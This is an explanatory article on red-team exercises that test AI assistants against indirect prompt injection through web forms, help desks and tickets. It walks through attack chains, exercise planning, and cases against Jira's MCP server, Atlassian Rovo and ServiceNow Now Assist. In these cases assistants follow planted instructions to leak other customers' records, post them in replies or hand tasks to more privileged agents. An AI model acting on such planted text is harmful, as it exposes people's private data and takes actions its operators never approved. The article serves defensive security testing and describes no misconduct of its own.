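# Red-team exercises that test AI applications against prompt injection through public-facing services

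## What a prompt injection exercise tests

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. It became a practical concern for ordinary organisations once they connected language models to their inboxes, customer records and help desks, because outsiders write much of the text in those systems. In a prompt injection exercise, security researchers pose as outsiders and submit text through a public-facing service, which is any channel that lets people outside an organisation send it text (a web form, a help desk, an inbox, a public issue tracker). They then check whether an AI assistant inside the organisation leaks data or takes an action that its owner never approved.

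A stranger might fill in the contact form on a company's website with a question about delivery times, then add a sentence asking any AI system that reads the entry for other customers' details. The form is meant to take text from strangers, so it accepts the entry, and the company's software files it with the rest. Later, an employee asks the company's AI assistant to summarise the new entries and answer the simple ones. The assistant follows the added sentence, looks up the other customers and puts their details into its reply. The stranger does not have to guess a password. Researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because it requires no mistake by the victim, only normal use of the assistant.

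### Instructions and data in one stream

Before the assistant answers, the software around it joins the firm's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the form entries into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this makes the assistant vulnerable, because a model is useful for following instructions written in ordinary language but cannot reliably rank them by where they came from.

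Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a form field and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. Developers can label the form entry or instruct the model to treat it as untrusted data. *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (MITRE ATLAS, 2026), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the American non-profit MITRE, lists such an instruction among its mitigations. But the model reads the warning and the planted sentence as part of the same text, and it may still follow the planted sentence. A model's responses also vary from run to run, so an entry that fails on one attempt may succeed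 on the next.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in content that the model reads while working, such as a ticket or an email, and they take effect when someone else uses the assistant. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, takes its *LLM Prompt Injection* entry from ATLAS. The entry makes the same distinction and adds a "triggered" form, which a user's action or an event in the system activates.

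The distinction matters mostly because of permissions. A person who types into a shop's public chatbot can ordinarily use only the functions the shop has opened to the public, whereas the stranger in the example gained whatever access the assistant had on the employee's behalf.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own rules, for instance to obtain a dangerous recipe that it would normally refuse to give. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, which concerns who gives the instruction rather than which rule the model breaks. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that does not concern them. Usage varies, however, and MITRE's definition of direct injection covers attempts to generate harmful content, which Willison would call jailbreaking. An attacker can also use both at once.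 PromptRiskDB's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, describes an October 2024 exercise in which the security firm HiddenLayer planted instructions in a PDF file and used jailbreaking techniques inside them to get past the model's guardrails.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., February 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed into the application directly. The paper argued that an attacker with no access to the application could plant text where the application would later retrieve it, and that processing such text amounts to running untrusted code. It sorted the possible harms into categories from conventional computer security, including data theft, fraud, malware and loss of service.

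To test prompt injection safely, researchers built a chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it imitation tools: a web search, a page viewer, an email account, an address book and a small memory. Every tool returned prepared content, and nothing could reach a real system. In one test, the application read an email containing planted instructions and forwarded it to the contacts in the user's address book, spreading the instructions to other mailboxes like a computer worm. In another, the planted text caused the application to save it in memory. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation. It then followed the planted instructions again.

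They also tested a live product, Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, by putting instructions into a page on their own machine that the assistant could read through the browser. Bing Chat blocked certain instructions when a user typed them but let them through when they came from the page. The weakest demonstration was against code completion, where planted text had much less effect inside larger programs. The paper showed that indirect injection was possible in several kinds of application, but it did not count how often each attack worked, so it did not establish how likely any of them was to succeed.

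### The five links of an attack

An attack through a public-facing service has to pass five links in order, and each depends on the one before.

In the first stage of the attack, entry, an outsider submits text and the service accepts it. A firm could stop the attack here by replacing the free-text box on its form with a menu of fixed choices, but the form would be much less useful.

The text is then stored in a customer record, a mailbox or a search index until an assistant retrieves it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, lists this delay, which can last weeks, as one of the differences between attacks on agents (language models that can call tools) and attacks on plain chatbots. Chu also found no benchmark in the surveyed work that evaluates attacks that persist from one session to a later one. If the firm quarantines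 outside submissions or keeps them out of the index that the assistant searches, the text does not reach the assistant.

The third link is reading, when the assistant takes in the stored text as part of its input. A firm can cut this link completely by barring the assistant from records that outsiders wrote. It can also leave the records open and rely on the model, or on a filter in front of it, to recognise the planted sentence, but that only makes a successful attack less likely. Willison is scathing about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep submitting a form until one attempt gets through.

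Next, the assistant runs a search, opens a record or calls some other tool, using permissions that the stranger does not have. The database receives a valid request from a valid account, so ordinary access control does not block it. Chu attributes every surveyed attack at this level to "principal trust inversion", roughly trust placed in the wrong party, although a single author coded all the papers and nobody checked the coding independently. An assistant that can see only the current entry and cannot change anything gives the stranger no additional access at this step.

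The last step is the exit, through which the data reaches the attacker or the unapproved action takes effect. The exit can be an email, or a web link or image whose address contains the stolen text. It can be blocked by an allowlist, which names the only destinations or actions a system permits, or by requiring a person to approve each message before it is sent. MITRE ATLAS recommends human approval for any action that is privileged, irreversible or visible from outside.

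Completely breaking any one link in the attack chain stops the attack, so an exercise tests the rest of the application as well as the model. A model that follows every planted instruction does little harm in an application with no private data and no way to send data out, but a more resistant model with broad permissions may do harm after a single failure.

Vendors have mostly responded to this kind of data theft by blocking the route through which the data leaves. Willison lists 14 products in which he had seen it, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in this way. These fixes stop the theft that researchers reported, but the model is still as likely to follow planted text as before, so a new feature that can send data out by another route can make the attack possible again.

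### The lethal trifecta

Willison considers an assistant exposed if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta." An assistant with all three can be tricked into sending private data to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this form of theft.

Untrusted content covers the first three links (entry, storage and reading), through which a stranger's text reaches the model. Private data corresponds to the use of permissions, and outside communication corresponds to the exit. The trifecta is quicker to apply because a buyer can check a product against it without knowing how the product stores its records, but the five links are better for finding where a control failed.

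Public-facing services easily meet the three conditions because the channel that takes in text from outsiders often also sends replies to them. For example, an assistant that answers support tickets reads the customer's message and posts a reply that the customer can read. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, made this point about a server that Atlassian had built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. That single server could read private records, take in text from public tickets and post replies to them. He doubted that Atlassian could fully fix such a design, and advised it to block replies that outsiders could see unless a person had confirmed them.

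The trifecta works well as a test for data theft, but some attacks don't need to steal data. HiddenLayer's planted PDF led the assistant to run a command that destroyed the user's files. In August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity sent an email that caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to show the attacker's bank details to an employee who was looking up where to send a payment. The employee's own transfer would have caused the harm, without any confidential data having to leave the company. An organisation that has closed every outgoing channel may therefore still be exposed, so the fifth link has to include actions as well as data.

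### MITRE's definition, and exercises as against incidents

MITRE D3FEND's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* (AML.T0093) describes the opening part of the chain. An adversary introduces malicious prompts into the victim's system through a public-facing application, intending an AI to ingest them later and produce an effect downstream. The entry gives three ways the prompts can reach an AI. A retrieval system, which fetches stored documents and adds them to the text the model reads, may index the planted text. A rule may start an agent automatically when the text arrives. An employee may also ask an assistant about the text, as in the contact-form example.

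Any application that accepts text from the public can be a target. MITRE names email, the shared document systems OneDrive and Google Drive, and service desks or ticketing systems such as Jira. It also includes instructions inside images, screenshots and invoices that software converts to text. Planted prompts may stay in place for a long time and affect several users and AI tools, so ATLAS lists the technique under two attacker aims, Initial Access (gaining a first foothold) and Persistence (keeping it).

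The definition ends at an unspecified "downstream effect", and other entries in the catalogue cover the later steps. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Link | In the contact-form example | Part of the trifecta | Nearest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The stranger submits the form | Untrusted content | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| Storage | The firm's software files the entry | Untrusted content | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
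| Reading | The assistant summarises the entry | Untrusted content | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Use of permissions | The assistant looks up other customers | Private data | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Exit | The reply carries their details to the stranger | Outside communication | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique on a three-level scale, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced in September 2025. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. An exercise and an incident therefore differ in who attacked and why, but may follow the same technical path.

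PromptRiskDB grades AML.T0093 as "demonstrated" and labels all eight of its linked case studies, dated from January 2023 to June 2025, as exercises. Only three involve a help desk or an inbox. Most of the others rely on a file or shared document that the victim opens, and in the oldest the attacker typed into a public mathematics application, which is direct injection. There is therefore less published evidence for attacks through tickets and emails than the count of eight suggests. The grade also does not show that criminals have not used this route, because researchers publish their successes, while a company that loses data this way may never notice or may prefer not to say.

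## How an exercise is planned and run

Whether an organisation's help desk is exposed depends on what its own assistants can read and do, so the organisation cannot find out from published cases. It has to let someone attack its systems on purpose, which security staff call red teaming. Much of the planning goes into keeping the attack from hurting anyone, and the rest into deciding what would count as a result before anyone submits the first ticket.

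The method for these exercises is still being developed. *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, a project page from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists a first manual with an eight-phase procedure. NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to it, reported in July 2026 that the manual was still open for public comment. Most of the groundwork is older than language models and appears in the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2008.

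### Authorisation and scope

Testers need written authorisation before they start, because without it they are intruders. They call this document the rules of engagement. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before the test, that let the team carry out defined activities without asking for permission again. The document should name the systems that testers may attack and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing.

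It can be hard to work out who must authorise a test of an AI assistant in writing, because the help-desk software may belong to one vendor and the model to another, while the customer records are in the organisation's own database. NIST advises that when a third party owns part of the network, that owner must usually consent in writing too. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud test the resources they own. Outside firms may also test those resources with the owner's explicit written authorisation, but Microsoft does not grant it on the customer's behalf.

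Researchers without a client need permission from the vendor. They often get it through a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay for reported flaws) or a safe harbour (a published promise of legal protection for good-faith testing). In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which hosts such programmes, announced a safe harbour for AI research because legal ambiguity was slowing researchers down. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of serious abuse risks even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability.

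The scope must also specify the system being tested. The AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* calls for the exact model or application version, the connected tools, the retrieval sources and the state of the assistant's memory. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through the exercise, a refusal by the new model is weak evidence of how the old one would have responded.

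### From the attacker to the stopping rule

Google's AI red team begins each exercise by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). For a public-facing service, it is usually right to assume a weak attacker who has no account or inside knowledge but can submit text repeatedly and read the responses. Testers may still want more information than this attacker would have. The security firm SRLabs tests first as a plain user, then with knowledge of the prompt structure and tool connections, and finally with access to the source code (*AI Security*). If the team finds a flaw using the source code, it must confirm that the flaw can be exploited from outside before claiming that a stranger could use it.

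The team next lists every channel through which an outsider's text can enter. These include forms and inboxes, but also less obvious channels such as attachments, product reviews, calendar invitations and voicemail transcripts. The team then maps which assistants read each channel, and whether they do so on arrival, on a schedule or when an employee asks. It can check the map by submitting a harmless, unusually worded message and searching for where it ends up. For example, the help-desk assistant may read a ticket today, and a second assistant with wider permissions may later use the same ticket to write a monthly summary for managers.

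For each assistant on the map, the team records what it can access. Van Tuyl (2026) reduces this to four questions in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*: what identity the organisation gave the system, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access. The team should take the answers from the access tokens and service accounts, since product documentation describes only what the assistant is for.

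The goal should be a concrete outcome, such as a particular record reaching a particular outside address. SRLabs does not treat odd output alone as a vulnerability and pursues an attack until it causes a real action or disclosure. Microsoft applied a similar standard in its 365 Copilot bounty, which ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 for participants in a hacking event. It offered up to $30,000, but typically nothing for an injection that affected only the attacker, a leak of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or a model that only appeared to run code.

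The stopping rule applies when an attack succeeds as well as when something goes wrong. Microsoft forbids testers of its online services from exploiting a flaw beyond the initial proof of concept. Testers who come across data they have no right to see must stop immediately, notify Microsoft, delete the data and acknowledge the access in their report. If a real intruder is discovered during a test, NIST recommends that testers leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds. The plan should also limit the number of unsuccessful attempts and name the person who can halt the exercise.

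### Replica, own account or production system

A researcher without a client can build a replica, as Zenity did with a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A successful attack on a replica proves that a design can fail, but not that any particular company's agent will, because the researcher chose the replica's permissions and may have left out a filter that the company uses. NIST warns that test and production environments usually differ, so testers who work only on a copy can also miss flaws in the live system. A replica puts almost nobody at risk, provided its tools cannot reach real mailboxes or records.

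Testing a vendor's product from the researcher's own account gives stronger evidence against the vendor, because customers use the same product with its current filters in place. Microsoft encourages researchers to create test accounts and trial tenants (a tenant is one customer's separate area of a cloud service) and to try to bypass system prompt restrictions there. To check whether data can cross from one customer to another, the researcher opens two accounts and attacks one from the other. This testing puts other customers on the same infrastructure at risk, so Microsoft prohibits denial-of-service tests and automated testing that generates excessive traffic. The rule on automated testing also limits how often a researcher can repeat an injection.

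A test run on the tester's own account cannot show how much a given organisation would lose, because organisations connect their assistants to different data. Vendors may also decline responsibility for what customers build. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excluded insecurely designed agents that users had created, so whoever builds such an agent has to arrange its testing.

Only a test on a client's production system shows what a stranger could obtain from that client today. Such a test can also do damage, because the assistant may open a real customer's file or message someone outside the organisation, and an employee unaware of the exercise may act on a false answer. Google limits its exercises to systems that its parent company Alphabet fully owns and manages, and Fabian and Rosenblatt state that none of them has access to real customer data. A cautious team can develop the attack on a copy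 of the system, then confirm it with one attempt on the live system, against a record planted for the purpose.

### Planted data, stand-ins and clean-up

A planted record describes an invented customer and contains a detail that appears nowhere else, such as a made-up reference number. If that number turns up in an outside mailbox, testers have proof of a leak without exposing a real person's data. Google's testers use synthetic accounts in this way. In a production system, however, an assistant told to look up "other customers" will find the real ones, so the test has to name the planted record, or the organisation has to restrict the assistant to planted records while the test runs.

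Testers replace damaging actions with harmless ones that leave the same trace. An email tool can write its messages to a file, and a payment tool can record an amount without moving money. Greshake and colleagues' imitation tools worked this way. Some evidence is lost, because a message written to a file never reaches the mail filter that might have blocked it. The test shows that the assistant tried to send the message, but not whether it would have arrived.

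Google's rules of engagement require a detailed activity log. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the log provides an audit trail that protects both the live systems and the testers, helps the defending team tell the exercise from a real attack, and lets both sides later review what the defenders noticed and missed. An injection test requires recording more than the times and commands in an ordinary log. Van Tuyl advises testers to record inputs, outputs and the conditions around each success, because the same text can produce different results. SRLabs adds that a network monitor records only what crossed a boundary. The software that calls the model can record which tool the assistant used and with what arguments.

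Clean-up matters more in these exercises than in many security tests, because a ticket left in the queue could trigger an assistant months later, when nobody remembers the exercise. Testers have to remove the test tickets, any copies in search indexes and entries in the assistant's memory, and reverse the changes the assistant made. NIST also calls for organisations to disable or delete the accounts they created for the test and securely dispose of the data collected.

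### A help-desk assistant, worked through

Suppose a company called Northmere Water takes billing questions through a web form. Each submission becomes a ticket. When an employee opens a ticket, an AI assistant summarises it, looks up the customer's account and drafts a reply. Northmere authorises a test on a copy of the system that has the live system's permissions but contains only invented customers. The assumed attacker is a stranger who can use the form and read replies in their own mailbox.

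The testers make a table of the capabilities the assistant needs for this job and those its service account allows. The table follows an illustrative one from SRLabs, in which a ticket assistant needs two of six capabilities but has all six.

| Permission | Needed | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket that the employee has opened | Yes | Yes |
| Search the public help pages | Yes | Yes |
| Read the account of the customer who wrote the ticket | Yes | Yes |
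| Draft a reply for the employee to check | Yes | Yes |
| Read every other customer's account | No | Yes |
| Read every other ticket | No | Yes |
| Send a reply without the employee's approval | No | Yes |
| Change the contact address on an account | No | Yes |
| Issue a refund | No | No |

The assistant has four permissions it does not need. Two of them, reading other accounts and sending replies without approval, would together let a stranger obtain another customer's details by submitting a ticket. The testers therefore create an account for an invented customer, Mrs Hale, with a unique reference number, and try to make the assistant send that number to the stranger's mailbox. The attack succeeds if the number arrives and the tool log shows that the assistant opened her account and sent the reply in a session where the employee had asked only for a summary. If the log shows that the assistant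 opened the account but the mailbox stays empty, the text planted in the ticket made the assistant misuse a permission, but something else stopped the number from getting out. This is a lesser finding but should still be reported.

Access to other tickets needs a separate test with a planted ticket, because Northmere could fix one kind of access and forget the other. The assistant also has permission to change contact addresses, so a stranger could redirect Mrs Hale's mail and receive her future bills. Blocking outgoing messages would not prevent this. The evidence would be in her account history, which should show an address change made under the assistant's identity without a request from the employee. For refunds, the testers only need to confirm that the payment system rejects the assistant's credentials.

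The table doesn't cover harm that occurs when an employee acts on a false statement from the assistant. For example, a ticket could cause the assistant to tell the employee that the company has already verified the ticket writer's identity, and the employee might then disclose account details by hand. The assistant uses only permissions it needs in such a case. To find these cases, testers have to identify which of the assistant's statements employees act on without checking.

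Each test also needs a comparison run using the same ticket without the planted instruction, to check whether the assistant opens other accounts anyway. If the assistant says it sent an email, a matching log entry is needed to confirm it.

### Two commissioned tests

SentinelOne's *Breaking the Black Box* describes a test of "EduBot" (a pseudonym), a chatbot that a government office used to answer residents' questions about education. It was a black-box test, meaning the testers had no access to the chatbot's code or instructions. They typed their attacks into the chat themselves, so the injection was direct. EduBot was stateless, meaning it kept no information between conversations.

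EduBot refused plain commands, role-play and a teaching pretext, and switching between Arabic and English did not help. Later attempts succeeded. SentinelOne infers that the filter judged the apparent purpose of each request and that the check on the finished answer missed harmful content. The testers got EduBot to produce a link to a hostile site inside markup that could have run as a script if another application had displayed it unchecked. They also obtained what they describe as a near-verbatim copy of the system prompt. They had no original to compare it with, but one leaked instruction matched their earlier observation that EduBot answered questions about its own workings as if it were speaking to a child.

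When the testers asked for student data, EduBot replied that it did not have any. SentinelOne concludes that the bot could use only the material its retrieval system supplied, and calls this a strong defence. The filters had failed, but there were no private records for an injection to expose.

In the second case, Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) reports that a routine scan of a client's internet-facing systems found a development version of a chatbot. The site automatically logged in all visitors as administrators and let them read the chat history. The tester spent an hour on prompt injection and got nothing usable, but the chatbot explained that it turned users' requests into database queries for other agents to run, and it listed the tables those agents could read. When the tester asked for everything in a customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was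 too large and offered the first 100 rows. The tester accepted and received real, highly sensitive customer data.

Black Lantern Security reported the flaw as excessive agency leading to the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP uses "excessive agency" to mean giving a model more capability or freedom than its task requires. The site was offline before the end of the business day. Retrieving a single row would have proved the flaw while exposing less data, and a stopping rule should settle such decisions in advance.

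Injection succeeded against the chatbot that had no private data or tools, while the chatbot that resisted it disclosed customer records. Counting successful injections would therefore have wrongly ranked the second chatbot as safer. A hijacked chatbot without private data or tools can still embarrass its owner or mislead a resident. Because these are only two cases, both published by companies that sell security services, they cannot show how common either pattern is.

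### How much of the work is new

Black Lantern's finding fits the argument of Van Tuyl, vice-president of services at the security consultancy SpecterOps. He observes that most organisations build applications around someone else's model, and the risks he finds there are mostly old ones: excessive permissions, poorly separated duties and overly broad access tokens. Testers compromise an identity, find out what it can access, steal a token and move to the next system, much as they did before language models. He cites the Salesloft Drift incident, in which attackers stole credentials connected to a chatbot and used them to enter other companies' systems without needing an AI-specific exploit.

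SRLabs describes a similar case from its own work. A publicly reachable assistant had a debugging feature switched on, which led the researchers to administrator credentials and then to the identity tokens that the assistant held, without their having to attack the model. SRLabs cautions that this was one case and gives no base rate. Van Tuyl's claim also rests on his consulting experience, without published counts.

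Google has set up a dedicated AI red team, although Fabian and Rosenblatt agree that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after developers have built a model into a product and given it the ability to act. The team also attacks models in ways that conventional testers would seldom attempt, such as extracting training data, poisoning it, or planting a hidden backdoor in a model. Google has to defend against these attacks because it trains its own models, while a company that rents a model for its help desk mostly does not. The team also plans for attacks that nobody has yet seen in use, because real attacks on AI have been too rare to provide the breach history that ordinary defences rely on.

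Both accounts compare prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of people, and warn that results vary between attempts. Google often has its AI specialists work with its conventional red team, which may first break into an internal system so that the specialists can reach their target.

Testers disagree about where to start with a help desk. SRLabs checks configuration and identity first and the model last, an order that reveals the easiest way in. At Northmere, a configuration and identity review would find the four surplus permissions without anyone writing a malicious ticket, but only an injection test could show whether a stranger can use them through a ticket.

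## Support tickets that reach internal assistants in Atlassian and ServiceNow

In June 2025, researchers at the network security company Cato Networks ran a real test much like the invented one at Northmere. They targeted Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product, where customers file tickets through a web portal and staff answer them. A month earlier, Atlassian had launched an MCP server that lets outside AI tools, such as Anthropic's Claude, read and change records in Jira and in Confluence, its system for internal documents. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) showed that a stranger could use a ticket to reach those records through an employee doing ordinary work.

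### Borrowed permissions

The researchers posed as an outsider and filed a ticket that contained planted instructions. A support engineer then asked Claude Sonnet, which had access to Jira through the MCP server, to help resolve it. Claude followed the instructions, using one tool to collect details from other tickets and another to post them as a reply, which the researchers read in the portal.

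The outsider needs no internal account because every step that requires one happens in the engineer's session. Under the server's default sign-in method, Atlassian limits a connected AI tool to the user's existing permissions. Jira let Claude read the other tickets and post the reply because the engineer had permission to do both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attacker as an anonymous external user. SC Media's *Jira tickets become attack vectors in PoC ‘living off AI’ attack* reports that some portals accept tickets without a login.

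MITRE ATLAS lists the test as an exercise (AML.CS0039). The copy in PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI* classifies the tool calls as "privilege escalation", which is only loosely true because no account gained new rights. The log would show a support engineer reading tickets and answering one.

An attacker can receive stolen details through the ticket itself because a help desk has to show its replies to the person who asked the question. An allowlist of outside web addresses would not stop this, since the details never go to a server that the attacker runs. Having a person confirm such replies, as Willison advises, would guard against the leak. In Cato's test, the reply consisted of other people's tickets, and an engineer reviewing it before it went out would probably have noticed. SC Media points out that the danger arises when staff rely on the AI to read and resolve tickets automatically.

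Cato recommends blocking or flagging any remote MCP call that creates, adds or edits something, a rule its own product can enforce. Blocking these calls would have stopped Claude from posting the contents of other tickets in this test, but it would also stop it from posting legitimate replies. Claude could still read the other tickets and put their contents into a draft for the engineer to copy by hand.

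### What Cato's test left open

Cato's demonstration showed that the whole path could work, from the portal to the internal records and back. Waizel and colleagues do not report a success rate, which version of Claude Sonnet they used, or whether the engineer had to approve each tool call.

The researchers also found many companies with Atlassian service portals through an ordinary web search. The number of portals is a poor measure of exposure, because a portal is open to this attack only if someone handling its tickets opens them with an AI tool that can reach other records. Cato did not estimate how many organisations were handling tickets this way a month after the server's launch.

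Cato describes a second attack that it did not carry out, in which an intruder takes over the email account of a business partner who is allowed to submit enhancement requests. The intruder submits a request containing planted instructions. When a product manager uses AI to write a response, the assistant adds a comment to every open Jira issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. A test engineer opens the page the next day, and malware reaches the engineer's computer.

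In this version, the attack does not need the ticket or its reply to carry data out, so guarding replies to outsiders would not help. However, opening a web page does not normally install malware without a further flaw or another mistake by the user, and an identical comment suddenly appearing on every open issue might attract attention. The mass comment is the part of the scenario that follows most directly from the first test, because the MCP server could already write to tickets.

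### Atlassian's response to Cato

An Atlassian spokesperson told SC Media that the company was exploring "enhanced controls" for customers who connect MCP clients (the AI tools that connect to the server), and encouraged them to assess the risks of their own use. The statement did not dispute the finding or announce a specific fix.

In an undated note to customers that does not mention Cato, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action". It lists prompt injection among the risks and says AI models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions. It advises customers to give the AI only the access it needs, to require a person's approval before any action that changes data, and to log what the AI does. With an approval requirement, the engineer would have had to approve Claude's reply before it was posted. Narrower access would have limited the data an attacker could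 steal, but a support engineer often needs to see many customers' tickets, and the assistant has the same access.

Administrators can also restrict which AI tools connect to Atlassian and from which network addresses, and Atlassian's rules on external sites can keep staff from using the server to read other organisations' Atlassian sites. These controls help against an unapproved tool or a stolen login. They would have made no difference in Cato's test if the company had approved Claude and the engineer was working from the office, because the hostile text arrived as an ordinary ticket inside a permitted site. The list of approved tools also does not apply to tools that connect with an API token, a stored credential that lets software sign in without a person present.

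### Rovo and the web-search switch

The customers in Cato's scenario had chosen to connect an outside tool. Rovo, by contrast, is Atlassian's own assistant, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Atlassian switches it on by default for apps on its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Rovo searches Jira, Confluence and any connected services, such as Slack or Microsoft 365, with the signed-in user's permissions.

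In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the AI security firm PromptArmor shows how an attacker can steal data through Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. A user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the request requires, but then adds the text of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's server and opens that address. The server logs each address it receives, so the attacker can read the data in the log. Rovo does not ask the user for approval before it opens the address, and a user who returns to the chat later sees only suggested ticket updates.

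Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for the whole organisation. PromptArmor did so and the attack still worked, because the setting did not disable the tool that Rovo uses to open search results. The tool's request delivers the data even if Rovo ignores the page that comes back. An administrator could easily assume that the setting blocks all of Rovo's access to the internet. According to The Hacker News, Atlassian describes it as controlling whether users may add public websites to Rovo's sources, and does not say whether it covers an address that Rovo has composed itself.

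PromptArmor's more basic criticism is that Rovo can open an address it has just built. Atlassian could prevent this by letting Rovo open only addresses that a search returned or the user typed, unchanged. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from addresses in its own answers, which is another common way to leak data, but it did not demonstrate a complete attack through images. Removing the URL-opening tool might therefore not be enough.

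The Hacker News treats the web-search bypass as PromptArmor's claim because nobody had independently reproduced it. PromptArmor's published demonstration planted the text in an uploaded file. PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source, which would combine Cato's entry point with the route for getting data out of Rovo, but the demonstration did not test that combination. PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News objects that the victim must first give Rovo the poisoned file and then make a request. If the text were in a ticket already stored in Jira, the victim would only need to make the request.

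### Two Rovo reports, one confirmed fix

Another security company, Varonis, reported a separate flaw in Rovo at almost the same time, in *RovoBlast* (2026). The attacker put the instructions in a link. When an employee clicked it, Rovo opened with the attacker's text already entered as a request and ran it at once. The attack did not go through a help desk or any other public-facing service, but it ended much as PromptArmor's did, with Rovo fetching a web address that contained the stolen data.

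*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a public report by loacker on the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, includes a demonstration that extracted a private access key from a Confluence page. This is firmer evidence than Varonis's list of everything Rovo could reach, because the researchers got that list by asking Rovo, and an assistant can describe its own access incorrectly.

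| | Instructions in a file | Instructions in a link |
|---|---|---|
| Published by | PromptArmor | Varonis and loacker |
| Report to Atlassian | 23 May 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| First recorded reply or decision | 25 May 2026: thanks and a case number | 6 January 2026: accepted, with a $6,000 reward |
| Later contact | Follow-ups on 4 June and 29 July, with no further reply | The reporter checked the fix |
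| Fix | None confirmed by 8 August 2026 | 8 July 2026 |

Atlassian took eight months to fix the link flaw. PromptArmor waited about ten weeks before publishing on 5 August, when it said Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News checked three days later and found no update. Neither set of researchers had said whether the July fix affected instructions inside files, so the file attack has no confirmed fix, though Atlassian may have since changed Rovo without announcing it. Neither report contains evidence that criminals had used either method.

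Customers had some reason to think that malicious files could not trick Rovo. In April 2026, a volunteer who does not work for Atlassian posted *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* on the Atlassian Community forum. The post answered "No", arguing that Rovo handles file contents as data and that user content cannot override its system instructions. PromptArmor's result contradicts this. The post also quoted Atlassian's assurance that AI features cannot bypass product permissions. That may well be true, but it did not prevent this attack, because Rovo read only what the user was allowed to read and then sent it to someone the user had not chosen.

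Administrators can reduce the loss by limiting what Rovo can read. Varonis advises them to disconnect unused services and to deny Rovo access to legal, personnel and finance records. They can also block Rovo for individual apps, but according to The Hacker News, on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat remain available until administrators block it for all of them.

### One agent enlists another at ServiceNow

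In the Atlassian tests, a single assistant both read the planted text and acted on it. AppOmni, a company that looks for insecure settings in business cloud software, tested what happens when one agent reads the text and another acts on it. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of SaaS (online business software) security research, examined Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow. Large organisations use ServiceNow for support tickets and internal records.

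According to AppOmni, Now Assist agents can use each other to complete tasks because three conditions are met by default: the underlying language model supports the feature, ServiceNow groups agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team, and it marks each published agent as "discoverable" to others on the team. In the background, an engine assigns tasks and an "Orchestrator" searches the team for an agent suited to each one.

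Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and summarised them for categorisation. The other could read, create and update records across a set of related tables that included the tickets. He also created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but not open anyone else's.

1. The low-privileged user files a ticket. Its description contains planted instructions to copy the contents of another person's ticket into this one.
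2. The administrator starts the categorising agent on the new ticket. The agents now run with the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist uses those of the person who began the interaction unless someone has configured it otherwise.
3. The categorising agent reads the description and adopts the planted task, which calls for more than reading and summarising.
4. The engine passes the unfinished work to the Orchestrator, which finds the record-management agent on the same team.
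5. The record-management agent opens the other person's ticket and writes its contents into the attacker's.
6. The low-privileged user opens their own ticket and reads the result.

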